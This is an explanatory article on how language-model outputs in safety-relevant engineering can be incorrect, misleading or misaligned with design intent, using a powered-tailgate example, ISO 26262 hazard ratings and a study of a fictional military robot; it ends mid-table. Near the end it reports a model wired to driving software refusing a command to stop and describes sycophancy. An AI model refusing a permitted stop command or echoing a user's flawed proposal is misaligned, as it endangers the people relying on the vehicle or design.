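# Incorrect, misleading and misaligned language model outputs in safety-relevant engineering design

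## How language models are used in safety-relevant design

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. Engineers who design cars, spacecraft, medical devices and industrial machinery now use these models to draft requirements, architecture descriptions, hazard tables and test plans, which colleagues and suppliers then use to build the product. This work is safety-relevant if a mistake in it could contribute to harming people. Although the model does not operate the finished product, a wrong number in a requirement can carry through into the car's steering or the medical device's dosing.

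*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for rating the risk of these uses. One of its two scales rates how bad the consequences could be if a model's output is "incorrect, misleading, or misaligned with design intent". Design intent is what a design, or one part of it, is meant to achieve, under which conditions and why. Roughly, an incorrect output contradicts a fact, a calculation or its source, a misleading one leaves a competent reader with a false belief, and a misaligned one fails to serve the purpose of the design, though every line may be accurate. The phrase groups all three, and the central question for the rest of the subject is whether they should be treated separately, either because different checks catch them or because they carry different risks.

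### From need to release

In an electric car, for example, the drive torque control function reads the accelerator pedal and sets how hard the motor pushes. Its design starts from needs, which are what stakeholders want before anyone has chosen a solution. Here, the car should pull away smoothly, and it should not move unless the driver wants it to. Engineers gather needs from interviews, workshops, regulations and old complaints. *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of requirements practitioners, reports that people at this stage use models to prepare interview questions, summarise long documents and turn interview results into candidate requirements.

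A requirement is a checkable statement of what the system must do or be. For example, a requirement for this car might be "When the driver presses the brake pedal, the drive system shall reduce motor torque to zero within 200 milliseconds" (the number is invented). A model that drafts this sentence proposes the triggering condition, the quantity and the limit. Otten and colleagues list the typical tasks for language models: deriving requirements from system descriptions, use cases or legal texts, looking for gaps and contradictions, and linking each requirement to the standards that apply to it.

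The architecture then divides the work among parts, which here could be two pedal sensors, a control computer, the inverter that feeds the motor, and an independent monitor that can cut the power. Engineers use language models to query and summarise design documents, to keep linked artifacts (work products such as requirement sets and architecture models) consistent with one another, and sometimes to propose the architecture itself.

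Carmakers also carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) early on, usually before the architecture is settled. They list what could go wrong on the road if the function misbehaves and classify each case by risk. Unrequested drive torque is a standard entry. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 industrial HARA cases about this malfunction to test language models. The model receives the failure and a driving situation (manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, other traffic, speeds and relative positions). It must first write the hazardous event, the hazard and the persons at risk. It then gives three risk ratings, the safety level that follows from them, a safety goal (for instance, "prevent unintended forward movement at standstill"), and the fault tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it may lead to the hazardous event. Engineers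 derive further requirements from the safety goal, so the HARA feeds back into the document they began with.

For testing, a model may write test cases, scripts and test data, match tests to requirements, judge how much the tests cover, and help interpret the results. Before release, it may draft or update the user manual and assemble evidence that the product complies with the rules.

Engineers divide the checking into verification and validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as proof that the product meets each requirement, written as a "shall" statement, through test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment.

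The brake requirement above shows how a design can pass verification without meeting the need behind the requirement. On the test bench, the torque drops to zero in 180 milliseconds, which satisfies the requirement. But when a driver holding the car on a steep hill with the brake presses the accelerator to pull away, the car gets no torque and rolls backwards as the brake comes off. If a model wrote the test from the same requirement, the car would pass that test too, because the requirement doesn't mention hills.

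### How carmakers rate a hazard

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, requires three ratings for every hazardous event. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* lists the classes for each rating. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability) and describes how common the driving situation is, not how often the part fails. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable) and covers what people, mainly the driver, can do, not what the car's own electronics can do.

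The three ratings together fix the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). The higher the level, the stricter the development and checking that the standard calls for. Below A lies QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The standard gives the result as a lookup table, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces, and the table reduces to an addition. As long as no rating is zero, add the three numbers:

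| S + E + C | Level | Combinations (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | 1 |
| 9 | ASIL C | 3 |
| 8 | ASIL B | 6 |
| 7 | ASIL A | 8 |
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |

An event with a zero in any of the three gets no ASIL at all.

Suppose the car is waiting at a pedestrian crossing and the motor pushes it forward while people are walking in front of it. A pedestrian may be killed, so severity is S3. Drivers stop at crossings very often, so exposure is E4. The driver probably has a foot on or near the brake and can usually hold the car, so an analyst might rate controllability C2. The ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. Another analyst may think the pedestrians are too close for anyone to react and choose C3, which gives ASIL D. A third, who assumes the driver's foot is already firmly on the brake, chooses C1, which gives ASIL B.

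The difficulty in determining an ASIL lies in choosing the three ratings that are added to produce it. Wu and colleagues point out that these ratings depend on expert judgement about traffic, vehicle dynamics and what people can still control, while the ASIL follows from them mechanically. A one-step error in a single rating moves the result by one level within the range A to D, and a rating that is one step too low can turn an A into QM, which means the event no longer carries an integrity level. To help analysts agree, the engineering society SAE publishes *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023). It gives a recommended method and example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion, but covers only hazards that involve collisions.

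### What an early mistake costs

Each of these steps uses the output of an earlier one. If the engineers change one sentence of a requirement late in the project, they may also have to change the architecture, the code, dozens of tests and the manual. This is the reason for the common rule that errors cost more to fix the later they are found.

The numbers attached to this rule deserve some suspicion. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well language models judge requirements, gives a typical set. If correcting a requirement error costs 1 during the requirements phase, it costs roughly 8 in design, 20 at manufacturing, 100 at integration and test, and over 1,500 in operation. The paper attributes these figures to a 2004 NASA conference paper and a 2008 publication by the software economist Barry Boehm and others, rather than to its own measurements.

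*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, a NASA paper by Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), gives cost multipliers of 3 to 8 in design, 7 to 16 in manufacturing, 21 to 78 in integration and test, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. The often-quoted 1,500 is therefore about fifty times the low end of its range. The 20 and the 100 lie above these ranges, so they must come from the other source or from generous rounding. The NASA team used three methods, one of which worked through a hypothetical project, and had in mind something like a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite.

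Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, followed the trail further back. Nearly every citation they found led to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related work, and the book's curve rests on large software systems of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The NASA paper also contains a table of nine earlier cost estimates. Only one of the nine, Boehm's, had real project data behind it, and four were fictitious examples. (Menzies and colleagues do count the NASA paper's own material, from five projects, as evidence.)

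They then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort of fixing a defect later. That result does not carry over easily to cars. The projects were mostly small or medium-sized, many of them web portals or banking systems, and all followed the same development method. The comparison also stopped at delivery, before the phase to which the figure of 1,500 applies. Correcting a web portal does not require scrapping tooling or recalling vehicles. For physical products, it is believable that later fixes cost more, but the multipliers are best read as folklore with a partial basis in data. In safety-relevant work, an error discovered through an injury is worse than an expensive repair.

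### Why fluent text is no evidence of a calculation

A language model generates text one word fragment at a time. Training on a very large body of text has tuned it to assign a probability to every possible next fragment, given all the text so far. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. If an engineer asks how far a car travels while braking from 50 km/h at 8 metres per second squared, the correct answer is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or about 12 metres. A model may reach "12 metres" by writing out the formula step by step or, in many current systems, by running a small program. It may also produce that figure because similar figures often follow similar words. The wording does not reveal which method was used, and "21 metres" would read just as smoothly, so an engineer who needs to know has to see the calculation and check it. Shefa and colleagues note weaknesses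 in numerical and technical reasoning, and answers that vary when the same request is repeated. According to Otten and colleagues, small changes in phrasing can also alter the output substantially. Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, expect engineers to accept some wrong results simply because models can state false things convincingly.

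### How widely engineers use them

The best regularly updated figure comes from a quarterly survey of working-age adults in the United States. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports in its January 2026 entry that 63.1% of people in architecture and engineering occupations used generative AI for their jobs, up from 26.7% a year earlier. The rise seems real, but the exact numbers are unreliable. Each wave surveys about 5,000 people, of whom only a small share are architects and engineers, and the 26.7% was a low that followed a nine-point drop in a single quarter. The survey also counts any use at work, so an engineer who polishes emails counts the same as one who drafts hazard tables.

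*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same survey, calls adoption across the economy "widespread but shallow". Workers use the tools for many tasks, but the share of users does not exceed 70% for any detailed task and is below half for most.

The survey by Hess and colleagues gives more detail on the early steps of design. More respondents had used generative AI to specify requirements (about 66%) than to validate them (39%) or manage them (14%). The answers date from November 2024 to March 2025, which is old for this technology. Only 57 of the 130 people who began the questionnaire finished it, and most worked in Europe and in software.

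There is little data on how widely engineers use language models for safety-critical products. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) consider it now possible and attractive to use models for almost all tasks in engineering such systems, but warn that the results may fall short of the quality required. Their judgement doesn't show how many engineers use models this way. Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026) come closest to describing actual practice in *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*, which draws on 33 interviews at 28 organisations, including NASA, the energy company GE Vernova and several defence contractors. Most of the organisations were not running fully autonomous agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps with software tools on their own. They limited models to narrow, well-defined workflows in which people validated the output and remained accountable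 for the engineering. Interviewees blamed slow adoption more on scattered data, security rules and old software than on any lack of ability in the models. If they are right, use will spread as companies sort out their data and tools, even if the models don't improve.

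## Incorrect, misleading and misaligned outputs

Otten and colleagues name incorrect, misleading and misaligned outputs without defining any of them. Their definition of the impact scale covers only "incorrect or misleading behavior", omitting misaligned outputs, and they describe its levels in terms of mistakes, failures and inaccuracies. The omission looks like a drafting slip rather than a decision, but an engineer who works from the definition alone has no reason to look for an output that is accurate yet wrong for the product. Each of the three terms needs a test that an engineer can apply at a desk.

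### Three tests and one tailgate

This example and its numbers are invented. A carmaker is designing a powered tailgate that closes at the press of a button and must not trap a person. The only figure on trapping in the vehicle specification is a maximum closing force of 150 newtons (about the weight of a 15 kg suitcase). An engineer gives a language model this specification and asks it to draft requirements for the closing function.

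An incorrect output contradicts a fact, a calculation or its stated source. A reviewer can find the error by checking the source or repeating the calculation. For example, if the output says a tailgate's closing force shall not exceed 1,500 N and the specification gives 150 N, the output is incorrect. Comparing the two figures requires little knowledge of tailgates.

An output is misleading if a competent reader would infer something false from it, even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the model writes "150 N" and cites a published standard on powered doors. The number agrees with the specification, and the standard exists, but it covers hinge durability and contains nothing that supports the limit. A supplier's engineer who sees the reference will believe that a committee has examined 150 N for this hazard, and may skip the measurements that would have shown whether that force would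 injure a small child. If the model had stated that the standard sets the limit, the output would also be incorrect, but the harm would be the same.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines a hallucination as a statement that the evidence available for the task doesn't warrant, even if the statement happens to be true. If the specification had contained no limit and the model had invented the figure of 150 N, the figure might still be a good one, but the reader would be wrong about the reason to trust it.

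A misaligned output doesn't serve the design intent, however accurate it is. The test is whether the output serves the purpose in every intended condition. For example, the model might write the requirement "When the closing force reaches 150 N, the tailgate shall stop." The force stays within the limit, but the drive then holds the tailgate where it stopped, and a child with an arm under the edge stays trapped until somebody comes to help. The tailgate should have reversed. The requirement might be good enough in the usual condition, with an adult standing at the button, which is why the test has to cover every condition.

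| Output | Agrees with the source? | What would a competent reader infer? | Serves the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1,500 N | No | That 1,500 N is acceptable, which is false | No |
| Limit of 150 N, with an irrelevant standard | Yes, as to the number | That the standard backs the limit, which is false | Yes, as far as a limit can |
| Stop at 150 N | Yes | That the tailgate stops, which is true | No |

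The three kinds of output overlap, and the limit of 1,500 N fails every test. A wrong number usually misleads its readers too, and often defeats the purpose of the design. A sensible convention is to name an output after the test that catches it with the least effort, so that engineers can see which check their project lacked. Comparing an output with a source usually takes the least effort. Establishing whether a design serves its purpose in all conditions takes the most, and nobody can list every condition.

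### Intent as a baseline

Engineers used the phrase "design intent" long before language models. It is central to the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team of specialists searches systematically for ways a system could depart from what its designers intended. The method began in process industries such as chemical manufacturing and has since spread to software and other fields. IEC's international guide, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), defines design intent as the designer's "desired, or specified range of behaviour" for the properties that let an item fulfil its requirements. What a designer desires can differ from what the documents specify, and a misaligned output can meet the specification without doing what the designer wanted.

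The team splits the system into parts small enough to state the intent of each. It describes each part by its properties and combines every property with a set of guide words: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than" and, for timing, "early", "late", "before" and "after". Some combinations make no sense, but for each one that suggests a credible deviation, the team works out causes and consequences. For the closing drive of the tailgate, "more" with "force" gives a tailgate that presses harder than 150 N. "Late" with "reversal" gives one that lets go too slowly, and "no" with "reversal" gives one that never lets go.

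But the team can combine a guide word with "reversal" only if reversal is part of the stated intent. If a model has written the intent as "closes, and stops at 150 N", the guide words lead to a tailgate that doesn't stop or that stops too late. A tailgate that stops exactly as specified, but on top of a child, does not deviate from that intent. A good team may notice this hazard anyway, because IEC also asks for abnormal conditions and foreseeable misuse to be considered. However, verifying the intent is outside the scope of the study. The study leader should make sure it is accurate and correct, and the team then uses it as the baseline. IEC adds that most documented intents cover only basic functions and parameters under normal operating conditions, so the baseline is often incomplete. According to the abstract of *Design intent for hazard and operability studies* (2016), an article in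 a process safety journal, teams also often generate deviations from a short checklist of process parameters and so probably miss scenarios.

Automotive engineers use the same baseline to decide what counts as a fault. FAME's *Malfunctioning behaviour* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated driving, defines the term as a failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". By that definition, a tailgate that stops because its designers specified that it should hasn't malfunctioned.

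### Writing down the reason

HAZOP takes the design intent as an input. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discusses how to record it in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World*. She writes that the documentation of most complex systems is voluminous and often redundant or inconsistent, and that it sometimes omits why engineers did something the way they did. She proposes an intent specification, which contains only what a detailed specification normally includes but arranges it in seven levels: project management, the purpose of the system, the principles of its design, its architecture, the design of the components, their physical form, and operations. Each level provides reasons for the one below.

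Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist argue in *Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design* that ordinary specifications leave out the "why". One level gives the "what" and the next gives the "how", and nobody can infer the "why" from either. Engineers who guess it wrongly, or ignore it, make design errors. A language model that receives only such a specification is not given the "why" either. Its training data will contain the usual reasons behind similar designs, and those reasons may well be right for common products. They are less likely to be right for an unusual product, or for an ordinary one with an unusual user.

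*An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System*, by Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson, describes a real robot for waterproofing the roughly 17,000 heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the Space Shuttle. One of its rules gives control to the human operator rather than the computer after start-up and after any temporary shutdown. A line marked "Intent" explains that only the operator can judge whether the hangar floor is free of obstacles or whether the recovery has fully worked. If an engineer asked a language model to shorten the robot's work cycle, the model might rewrite the rule so that the computer resumes control by itself. The new rule would be clear and testable and would shorten the cycle, so without the line on intent, a reviewer would have little reason to object.

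Links between levels can carry such reasons through a whole design. *Application of a Safety-Driven Design Methodology to an Outer Planet Exploration Mission* (Owens, Herring and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a planetary lander. The accident to avoid is damage to the spacecraft, and the hazard is touching the surface at more than 10 metres per second, which a safety constraint forbids. Two design decisions enforce the constraint: a sensor that measures vertical speeds of up to 15 metres per second in either direction, and a contingency mode that starts when the speed exceeds 10 metres per second. An engineer can follow the links upward to learn why a decision exists and downward to learn how the design meets a goal. A language model that checked only whether the numbers agreed might reduce the sensor's range to 10 metres per second to match the constraint. The sensor could then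 no longer measure the forbidden speeds it was meant to detect.

Owens and colleagues also attach assumptions to the items that depend on them, so that a changed assumption prompts a new safety analysis. If the designers had assumed that an adult always watches the tailgate as it closes, later letting owners close it from a phone would break that assumption, even if no requirement changed.

Leveson is an author of all this work, which rests mainly on worked demonstrations. It shows that engineers can record intent in a usable form, but provides little evidence of how many errors this prevents or whether busy teams keep the records up to date.

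### Intent in the criteria for a good requirement

Requirements engineers already have a vocabulary for part of this. Shefa and colleagues reproduce criteria from the handbook of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), and three of these criteria involve intent.

A requirement is Correct if it accurately represents the need, source or higher-level requirement it derives from. "Stop at 150 N" accurately represents the force limit in the vehicle specification but misrepresents the need that the tailgate must not trap a person. Whether the requirement passes therefore depends on which of the two the reviewer compares it with, and a reviewer who has only the specification will choose the wrong one without knowing it.

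A requirement is Necessary if some need, source or higher-level requirement calls for it. A model asked for a complete set of requirements might add that the tailgate shall close within four seconds, even though nothing calls for this. The requirement sounds professional and is easy to test, but it obliges the designers to make a heavy panel move quickly towards anyone in its path. A reviewer who compares it with the source will find no contradiction, because the source doesn't mention closing time, so the reviewer also has to ask what need the requirement serves.

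A requirement is Appropriate if its intent and amount of detail suit the level of the system to which it applies. If a model drafting requirements for the whole vehicle prescribes a particular type of current sensor in the tailgate motor, it makes a decision that the designers of the drive should make. They may know that motor current rises too slowly in cold weather for the sensor to detect a child's arm caught in the tailgate.

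Another criterion, Unambiguous, requires a statement's intent to be clear and open to only one reading. "The tailgate shall stop" meets it perfectly, but a clearly stated purpose can still be the wrong one. Language models write clear sentences easily but seem to have more difficulty with questions of purpose. In tests by Shefa and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, missed every defect of necessity and a median of 89% of the defects of correctness.

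### What separates misalignment from a plain error

There are three reasons to think that a project can't treat a misaligned requirement like an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong number.

A reviewer cannot tell from the text alone whether a requirement serves its purpose. "When the closing force reaches 150 N, the tailgate shall stop" would defeat some purposes, but it may be a sound requirement for a delivery van whose tailgate must not swing open again and drop parcels into the road, provided the designers protect people in some other way. The text alone doesn't expose an error such as "1,500 N" either, but a reviewer can check that value against a line in the specification, whereas the purpose and its conditions may be spread over several documents and the memories of people who have left the company.

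Tests derived from the requirement will pass, as with the car that lost its torque on a hill. They will also pass when the requirement contains a wrong number, if the tester copies it. A tester who instead goes back to the vehicle specification and measures the closing force will catch the limit of 1,500 N at once, but will record 148 N for the tailgate that stops and approve it. To catch that fault, the tester has to start from the need, by placing a dummy arm under the edge and checking whether it comes free.

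A misread purpose can also affect many artifacts at once. If a model takes the purpose to be "limit the force", it may produce a hazard table that lists excessive force but omits entrapment, an architecture in which the contact sensor can cut the motor but not reverse it, tests that measure only force, and an owner's manual stating that the tailgate stops on contact. These artifacts agree with one another, which makes them look well made. A wrong number can spread just as far, but an engineer can replace it, whereas adding a reversal late in the project may require different electronics.

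Misaligned requirements led to extensive rework on TCAS, the collision avoidance system that warns pilots of other aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. Navarro and colleagues recount that the design didn't adequately cover a pilot who ignores the advice, in which case the system in the other aircraft has to change the advice it has already given. Experts discovered the gap about four years after the original requirements and system design were complete, when the system was about to be tested on commercial flights. Correcting it required extensive changes to the design and software, and some of these introduced subtle errors that took years to find and fix. People produced these misaligned requirements without a language model. Models add speed and volume, and a fluency that experienced reviewers may have learned to associate with someone who understood the job.

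### Is it a separate kind of fault at all?

One can object that misalignment is only an error against a requirement that nobody wrote down. If the specification included the sentence "on contact with a person, the tailgate shall reverse", "stop" would contradict it, so the same output would be incorrect instead of misaligned.

This is true, and ISO (2022) concedes something similar in ISO 21448, its standard on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles. The older standard ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the vehicle deviate from it. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without such a fault, for instance because the specification was insufficient. ISO grants that one could also interpret these insufficiencies as systematic faults, but separates them because they call for different measures, such as changing the specified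 function or testing with a wide range of scenarios. ISO 21448 covers functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand the vehicle's surroundings, and excludes existing functions with well-established methods of design and testing, so it may not apply to a tailgate. The reasoning still applies, because two faults deserve separate names if people must do different things to find them.

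Writing the missing requirement also doesn't fully solve the problem. A tailgate that reverses by five millimetres meets the new requirement but still traps the arm. Engineers can add a minimum distance, then a time limit, then a rule for a car with a nearly flat battery. Each addition turns another possible misalignment into an error that a simple comparison with the requirements will catch. This is a good reason to write intent down, although some ways to comply without serving the purpose will remain. The distinction between incorrect and misaligned outputs is best understood as practical, because it depends on what a project has recorded and shifts as the records improve.

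A harder problem is that the test for misalignment assumes an intent, and there may be none to consult. The process safety consultancy Primatech notes that there is no universal standard for what the design intent of a process should specify. After an accident, people can easily claim that the intent obviously included the case that went wrong, even though the designers may not have considered it.

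Floridi and colleagues offer a way to think about prompts that leave the intent open. People in different situations may type the same prompt. For each situation *h*, the set *P*(*h*) contains the statements that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. An answer is safe for all of these people only if it stays within the intersection of *P*(*h*) over every situation that could have produced the prompt. For example, an engineer could write "limit the closing force to 150 N and define what happens at the limit" for either the family car or the delivery van. The intersection contains the limit, but neither "stop" nor "reverse". A careful output would leave that choice open and include a question about it.

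However, their condition for a sound answer rules out unwarranted additions but allows omissions. An output that repeats the limit without mentioning what happens next would satisfy it, and the arm would be no safer. Alignment with intent therefore requires a further check for missing content.

Intent can also be disputed. The safety engineer wants the tailgate to reverse at the lightest touch. The product manager wants it to be less sensitive, having read complaints about tailgates that reopen whenever they meet a shopping bag or a frozen seal. An output that suits one of them is misaligned for the other, and the model isn't at fault for a disagreement within the company. It would be more honest to record the intent as unresolved than to mark the output as wrong. Trained evaluators can disagree too. In the study by Shefa and colleagues, three evaluators judged the requirements separately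 and then had to discuss their disagreements to agree on a reference answer.

The recorded intent may also be mistaken. Suppose the carmaker's documents give "stop on contact" as the intended behaviour, but the model writes "reverse". The output departs from the recorded intent but serves the need better, so a checker that enforces the recorded intent would remove the safer requirement. When the output and the recorded intent differ, engineers should therefore discuss which is wrong and decide by which better serves the need.

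### The output's alignment and the model's

In AI research, "alignment" usually refers to whether a model's goals, values or general behaviour match what people want. The two senses are easy to confuse, and one of the carmakers' own documents, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, combines them. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) quote its definition of value alignment, under which an AI system's behaviour should be "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". They point out that the document devotes only a few short sections to value alignment and that definitions of the term differ across the wider literature.

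The definition suits an AI system that acts inside a vehicle, where values and intent can conflict in a single moment. Feakins and colleagues found such a case when they connected four language models to software that turns spoken commands into driving actions. One model refused a command to stop. They attributed this to excessive refusal, a tendency that arises in the general-purpose model and conflicts with the function's purpose.

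A tailgate requirement written by a language model can miss its intent without the model having any aim of its own. The model received a force limit but no information about who might be under the edge, and it wrote a requirement that ends the movement at that limit because such requirements are common in engineering text. A model pursuing a hidden aim could write the same sentence, and the tailgate would be just as dangerous. An engineer can determine whether an output is misaligned with design intent from the output, the purpose and the conditions of use, without a theory of what goes on inside the model.

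How an engineer can prevent a repetition depends on the cause. The measures that Feakins and colleagues take from ISO/PAS 8800 include adversarial testing, instructions that specify values, and reward modelling, which trains a model on judgements of its answers. These measures test or change the model, so they would do little for an engineer who forgot to mention children and needs to put the purpose and conditions into the prompt. Sometimes the prompt and the model both contribute to the problem. Feakins and colleagues list sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with its user, among the further risks of language models. If the engineer's prompt already proposes that the tailgate should stop, a sycophantic model will polish the sentence and not mention the arm. A better prompt would help, and so would a model more likely to object.

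## Unsupported requirements and parameters

An engineer who asks a language model for a temperature limit or a unit cost will usually get one, even if the prompt provides no basis for it. In safety-relevant work, an unsupported value is a defect even if the value is good. Otten and colleagues point out that every design decision in systems engineering must be traceable and justified. If a limit has no source, a later engineer who wants to relax it can't find out what it was meant to protect, if anything.

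*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) examines such values most closely. Newer models had already replaced the ones it tested when it appeared in February 2025, so its results are little evidence of how often current models fail. It remains useful because it prints a model's answers next to those of experts, which lets readers see how each of the model's answers went wrong.

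### Fifty-two prompts about a military robot

The Bulldog is a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that finds landmines and attacks enemy vehicles. Staff at the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the people who manage US military purchases, invented it to teach systems engineering and wrote project documents for it. Topcu and colleagues divided these documents into 52 passages of a paragraph or two, wrote a prompt for each, and used the original passage as the answer key.

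Every prompt included the same introduction, which described the vehicle and three of its missions, told the model it was a systems engineer with over 30 years of experience, and asked for verbose text without phrases such as "as an AI language model". GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude answered each prompt separately, so no answer could draw on another.

The researchers tried three versions of the prompts. In the first, they asked for an attribute of the vehicle, such as rail transport, with a "threshold" (the minimum acceptable value) and an "objective" (the value to aim for). In the second, they also asked for a short reason why this would help soldiers. In the third, they added a length limit based on the length of the expert passage (four sentences in this example).

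To compare the two sets of text, they used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 on which 1 means that the machine and human texts have identical distributions. The software uses a language model to convert each passage into a list of numbers, then groups similar passages into clusters. *P*(*i*) is the share of the expert passages in cluster *i*, and *Q*(*i*) is the share of the model's passages. MAUVE measures how far *P* and *Q* each lie from blends of the two, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, for values of λ between 0 and 1. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*P*‖*R*) = Σ *P*(*i*) log(*P*(*i*)/*R*(*i*)), which is zero when *P* and *R* are identical. The distance from *Q* to *R* grows when the model writes passages that experts wouldn't, and the distance from *P* to *R* grows when experts write passages that the model doesn't. The score combines these distances and doesn't measure whether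 the passages are factually correct.

With the first two versions of the prompts, no model had a MAUVE score above 0.0003. With the third, which only added a length limit, GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.97 and Claude 0.99. Without the limit, the models' answers had varied widely in length, and one request for something "brief" had produced five paragraphs. These answers presumably fell into different clusters from the experts' short passages. MAUVE therefore measures the form of the answers here. If it measured the quality of the engineering, it would be odd for GPT-3.5 Turbo to outscore GPT-4, the more capable model.

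Topcu and colleagues compare the third version to having an expert at the keyboard. This seems generous, because asking for four sentences takes no expertise, and only someone who already had the expert text would know that four was the right number.

They then closely read Claude's replies to the third version, which had the highest score. Two people coded the answers independently, a third merged their findings, and the team searched for counterexamples. They found three recurring failures.

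### Premature requirements

Many of the prompts asked for parts of a Capability Description Document, which sets out what users need and so limits the problem before anyone writes requirements. Over half of the answers to 35 such questions contained "shall" statements without adequate support.

One prompt called for a very brief "environmental" attribute. The experts had written that the vehicle must comply with US environmental regulations and the environmental treaties the United States has signed. The model wrote that the vehicle shall operate between −20 and +60 °C, in sandstorms, rain, snow, fog and "adverse weather". The mismatch was partly due to the prompt because, as Topcu and colleagues acknowledge, the Pentagon's own architecture framework uses the word for conditions such as weather and terrain, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the experts meant the law.

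But the answer causes problems on either reading. No standard, analysis or mission description supports the two temperatures, and "adverse weather" is undefined. The list is also incomplete, which a reader may not realize. Hypothetically, a supplier might choose a radio that works down to −20 °C, and it might pass a cold chamber test at that temperature. If an army then sends the vehicle somewhere colder, the operator may lose the radio link needed to stop an armed machine.

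The experts also used the word "shall", for instance when they required the vehicle to fit in standard shipping containers, so counting "shall" statements only roughly measures how often a model settles something too early. The judgement of the people coding the answers matters more.

In another case, the prompt asked for the key performance parameters of the vehicle's data link with other forces. The experts set time requirements, including less than 10 seconds to pass on target data, and explained that timely data reduces the risk of friendly fire. The model instead set distances of at least 10 km between two unmanned vehicles, with an objective of 50 km. The introduction to the prompt had included information that made time important, namely that the Bulldog must hold its laser on a target for 5 to 10 seconds while an aircraft prepares to attack.

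### Unsubstantiated estimates

When asked for the cost of one vehicle, the model gave a threshold of $383 million and an objective of $351 million, about 640 and 700 times the experts' figures of $0.60 million and $0.50 million. According to Topcu and colleagues, an M1 Abrams tank costs about $15 million.

Another prompt asked for the total ownership cost, which covers buying, running and maintaining the whole fleet. The model's threshold was $25 million, and the experts' was $3,500 million, or 140 times as much. Part of this gap arises because the model counted six fiscal years and the experts counted 15 years of service. Scaling the model's figure to 15 years gives $62.5 million, which is still too low by a factor of 56.

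The two answers also contradict each other. If one vehicle costs $383 million, $25 million would pay for about a fifteenth of it, with nothing left for fuel or repairs. The model answered each prompt without seeing its other answers, so it could not detect the contradiction. An engineer who drafts a long document one prompt at a time creates the same conditions.

Both answers looked professional because they gave the fiscal year for the dollars, as an expert would, and included a threshold and an objective. Topcu and colleagues didn't expect the model to do a cost analysis, but they were concerned that it supplied numbers without a warning that they might be inaccurate.

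### Overspecification

The third failure is to add demands that sound relevant but that nobody needs. For logistics, the experts had specified operational availability, the share of time in which the vehicle is ready for use. They wanted more than 0.80, with an objective of more than 0.95, and gave the formula:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR + MLDT)

MTBF is the mean time between failures, MTTR is the mean time to repair, and MLDT is the mean wait for parts and transport. If a vehicle runs for 200 hours between failures, takes 10 hours to repair and waits 40 hours for parts, its availability is 200/(200 + 10 + 40), or 0.80.

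The model wrote instead that the vehicle shall operate for at least 96 hours without resupply, with an objective of 336 hours. Its rationale mentioned all three quantities in the formula but did not use them. A vehicle could meet the 96-hour requirement and still be unavailable much of the time. If the wait for parts in the example rises from 40 to 200 hours, availability falls to about 0.49, but the vehicle can still run for just as many hours on one load of fuel. The designers may also have made the vehicle heavier so that it can carry four days' supplies.

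The most safety-relevant example concerns "force protection". The experts asked for a probability of detecting mines above 0.95, with an objective above 0.99. The model's answer required the vehicle to protect soldiers, civilians, infrastructure and information from enemy attack, terrorism, accidents, natural disasters and disease. No test could show that a vehicle does this. The answer also omitted how many mines the vehicle misses, which is the number that matters most to the soldiers who follow it.

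### Sorting the examples

The table sorts the examples by the easiest check that would expose each one. The three failures don't correspond one to one with incorrect, misleading and misaligned outputs.

| The model's answer | Kind | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| −20 to +60 °C | Misleading | Ask where the two limits come from |
| Data link over 10 km | Misaligned | Compare it with the mission, which depends on seconds |
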